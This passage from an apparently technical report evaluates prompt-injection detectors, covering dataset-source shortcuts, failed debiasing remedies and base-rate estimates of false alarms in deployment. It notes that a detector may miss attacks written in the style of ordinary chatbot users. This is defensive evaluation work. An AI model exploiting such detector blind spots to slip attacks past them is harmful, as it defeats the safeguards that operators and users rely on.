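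Training on harmless LMSYS prompts would therefore probably reduce false alarms on other LMSYS prompts, but the detector might achieve this by learning to recognise LMSYS. Fomin trained a second classifier to name the collection a text came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Eleven of the collections contained only harmless or only malicious text, so a probe that recognises one of them can predict the label from that alone. If every LMSYS prompt in the training data is harmless, a detector can likewise learn to label anything that resembles LMSYS as harmless, and it may then miss an attack written in the style of an ordinary chatbot user.

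Fomin tried seven known remedies for this problem, including one that penalises a network for revealing which collection a text came from, and none helped much. The best raised average accuracy on left-out collections by 0.7 points, and the worst lowered it by 1.75 points.

A convincing test of public hard negatives would therefore have to meet at least two more conditions. The training data would need to include attacks in the same style as the new harmless prompts, much like the clean twins that Kale and Vishwanath made for tool outputs. The developers would also need to measure false alarms on another public collection that contributed nothing to the training data.

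### How many false alarms to expect in use

Test sets usually contain about as many attacks as harmless prompts, but real traffic contains very few attacks. If a share $\pi$ of all inputs are attacks, then

$$\frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{attacks caught}} = \frac{\text{false-positive rate} \times (1-\pi)}{\text{recall} \times \pi}.$$

With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, DeBERTa caught 98.4% of the attacks in Shire and Kim's ordinary test. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, then in a million inputs DeBERTa would catch 984 of the 1,000 attacks and flag 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless prompts. Only 9% of its flags would be correct, compared with 99% on a test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts.

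The thresholds that Shire and Kim chose for the best F1 score did worse. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, 7.0% of DeBERTa's flags and 3.8% of DistilBERT's would be correct, or about 13 and 25 false alarms for each attack caught. DeBERTa would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1% to have one false alarm per attack caught at the same recall.

These figures assume that harmless traffic resembles the ordinary test prompts. Some of it may resemble the public stress prompts instead, and DeBERTa flagged 31% of those. The overall rate then depends on the mixture:

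| Share of harmless traffic that resembles the public stress prompts | Overall false-positive rate | False alarms per attack caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 10 |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13 |
| 10% | 4.0% | 41 |

The calculation is rough because the 31% comes from a slightly different threshold, but it shows why a stress rate can't be read as an estimate of the false-positive rate in deployment, as Shire and Kim emphasize. A recipe site might belong in the first row, and a security company's help desk in the last or beyond it. Placing an application in the table requires a sample of its real traffic with checked labels. PIDS-Bench doesn't include such samples, and it covers only single prompts in English. Training on the 419 authored hard negatives would barely change any row, since DeBERTa still flagged 31% of the public prompts afterward.
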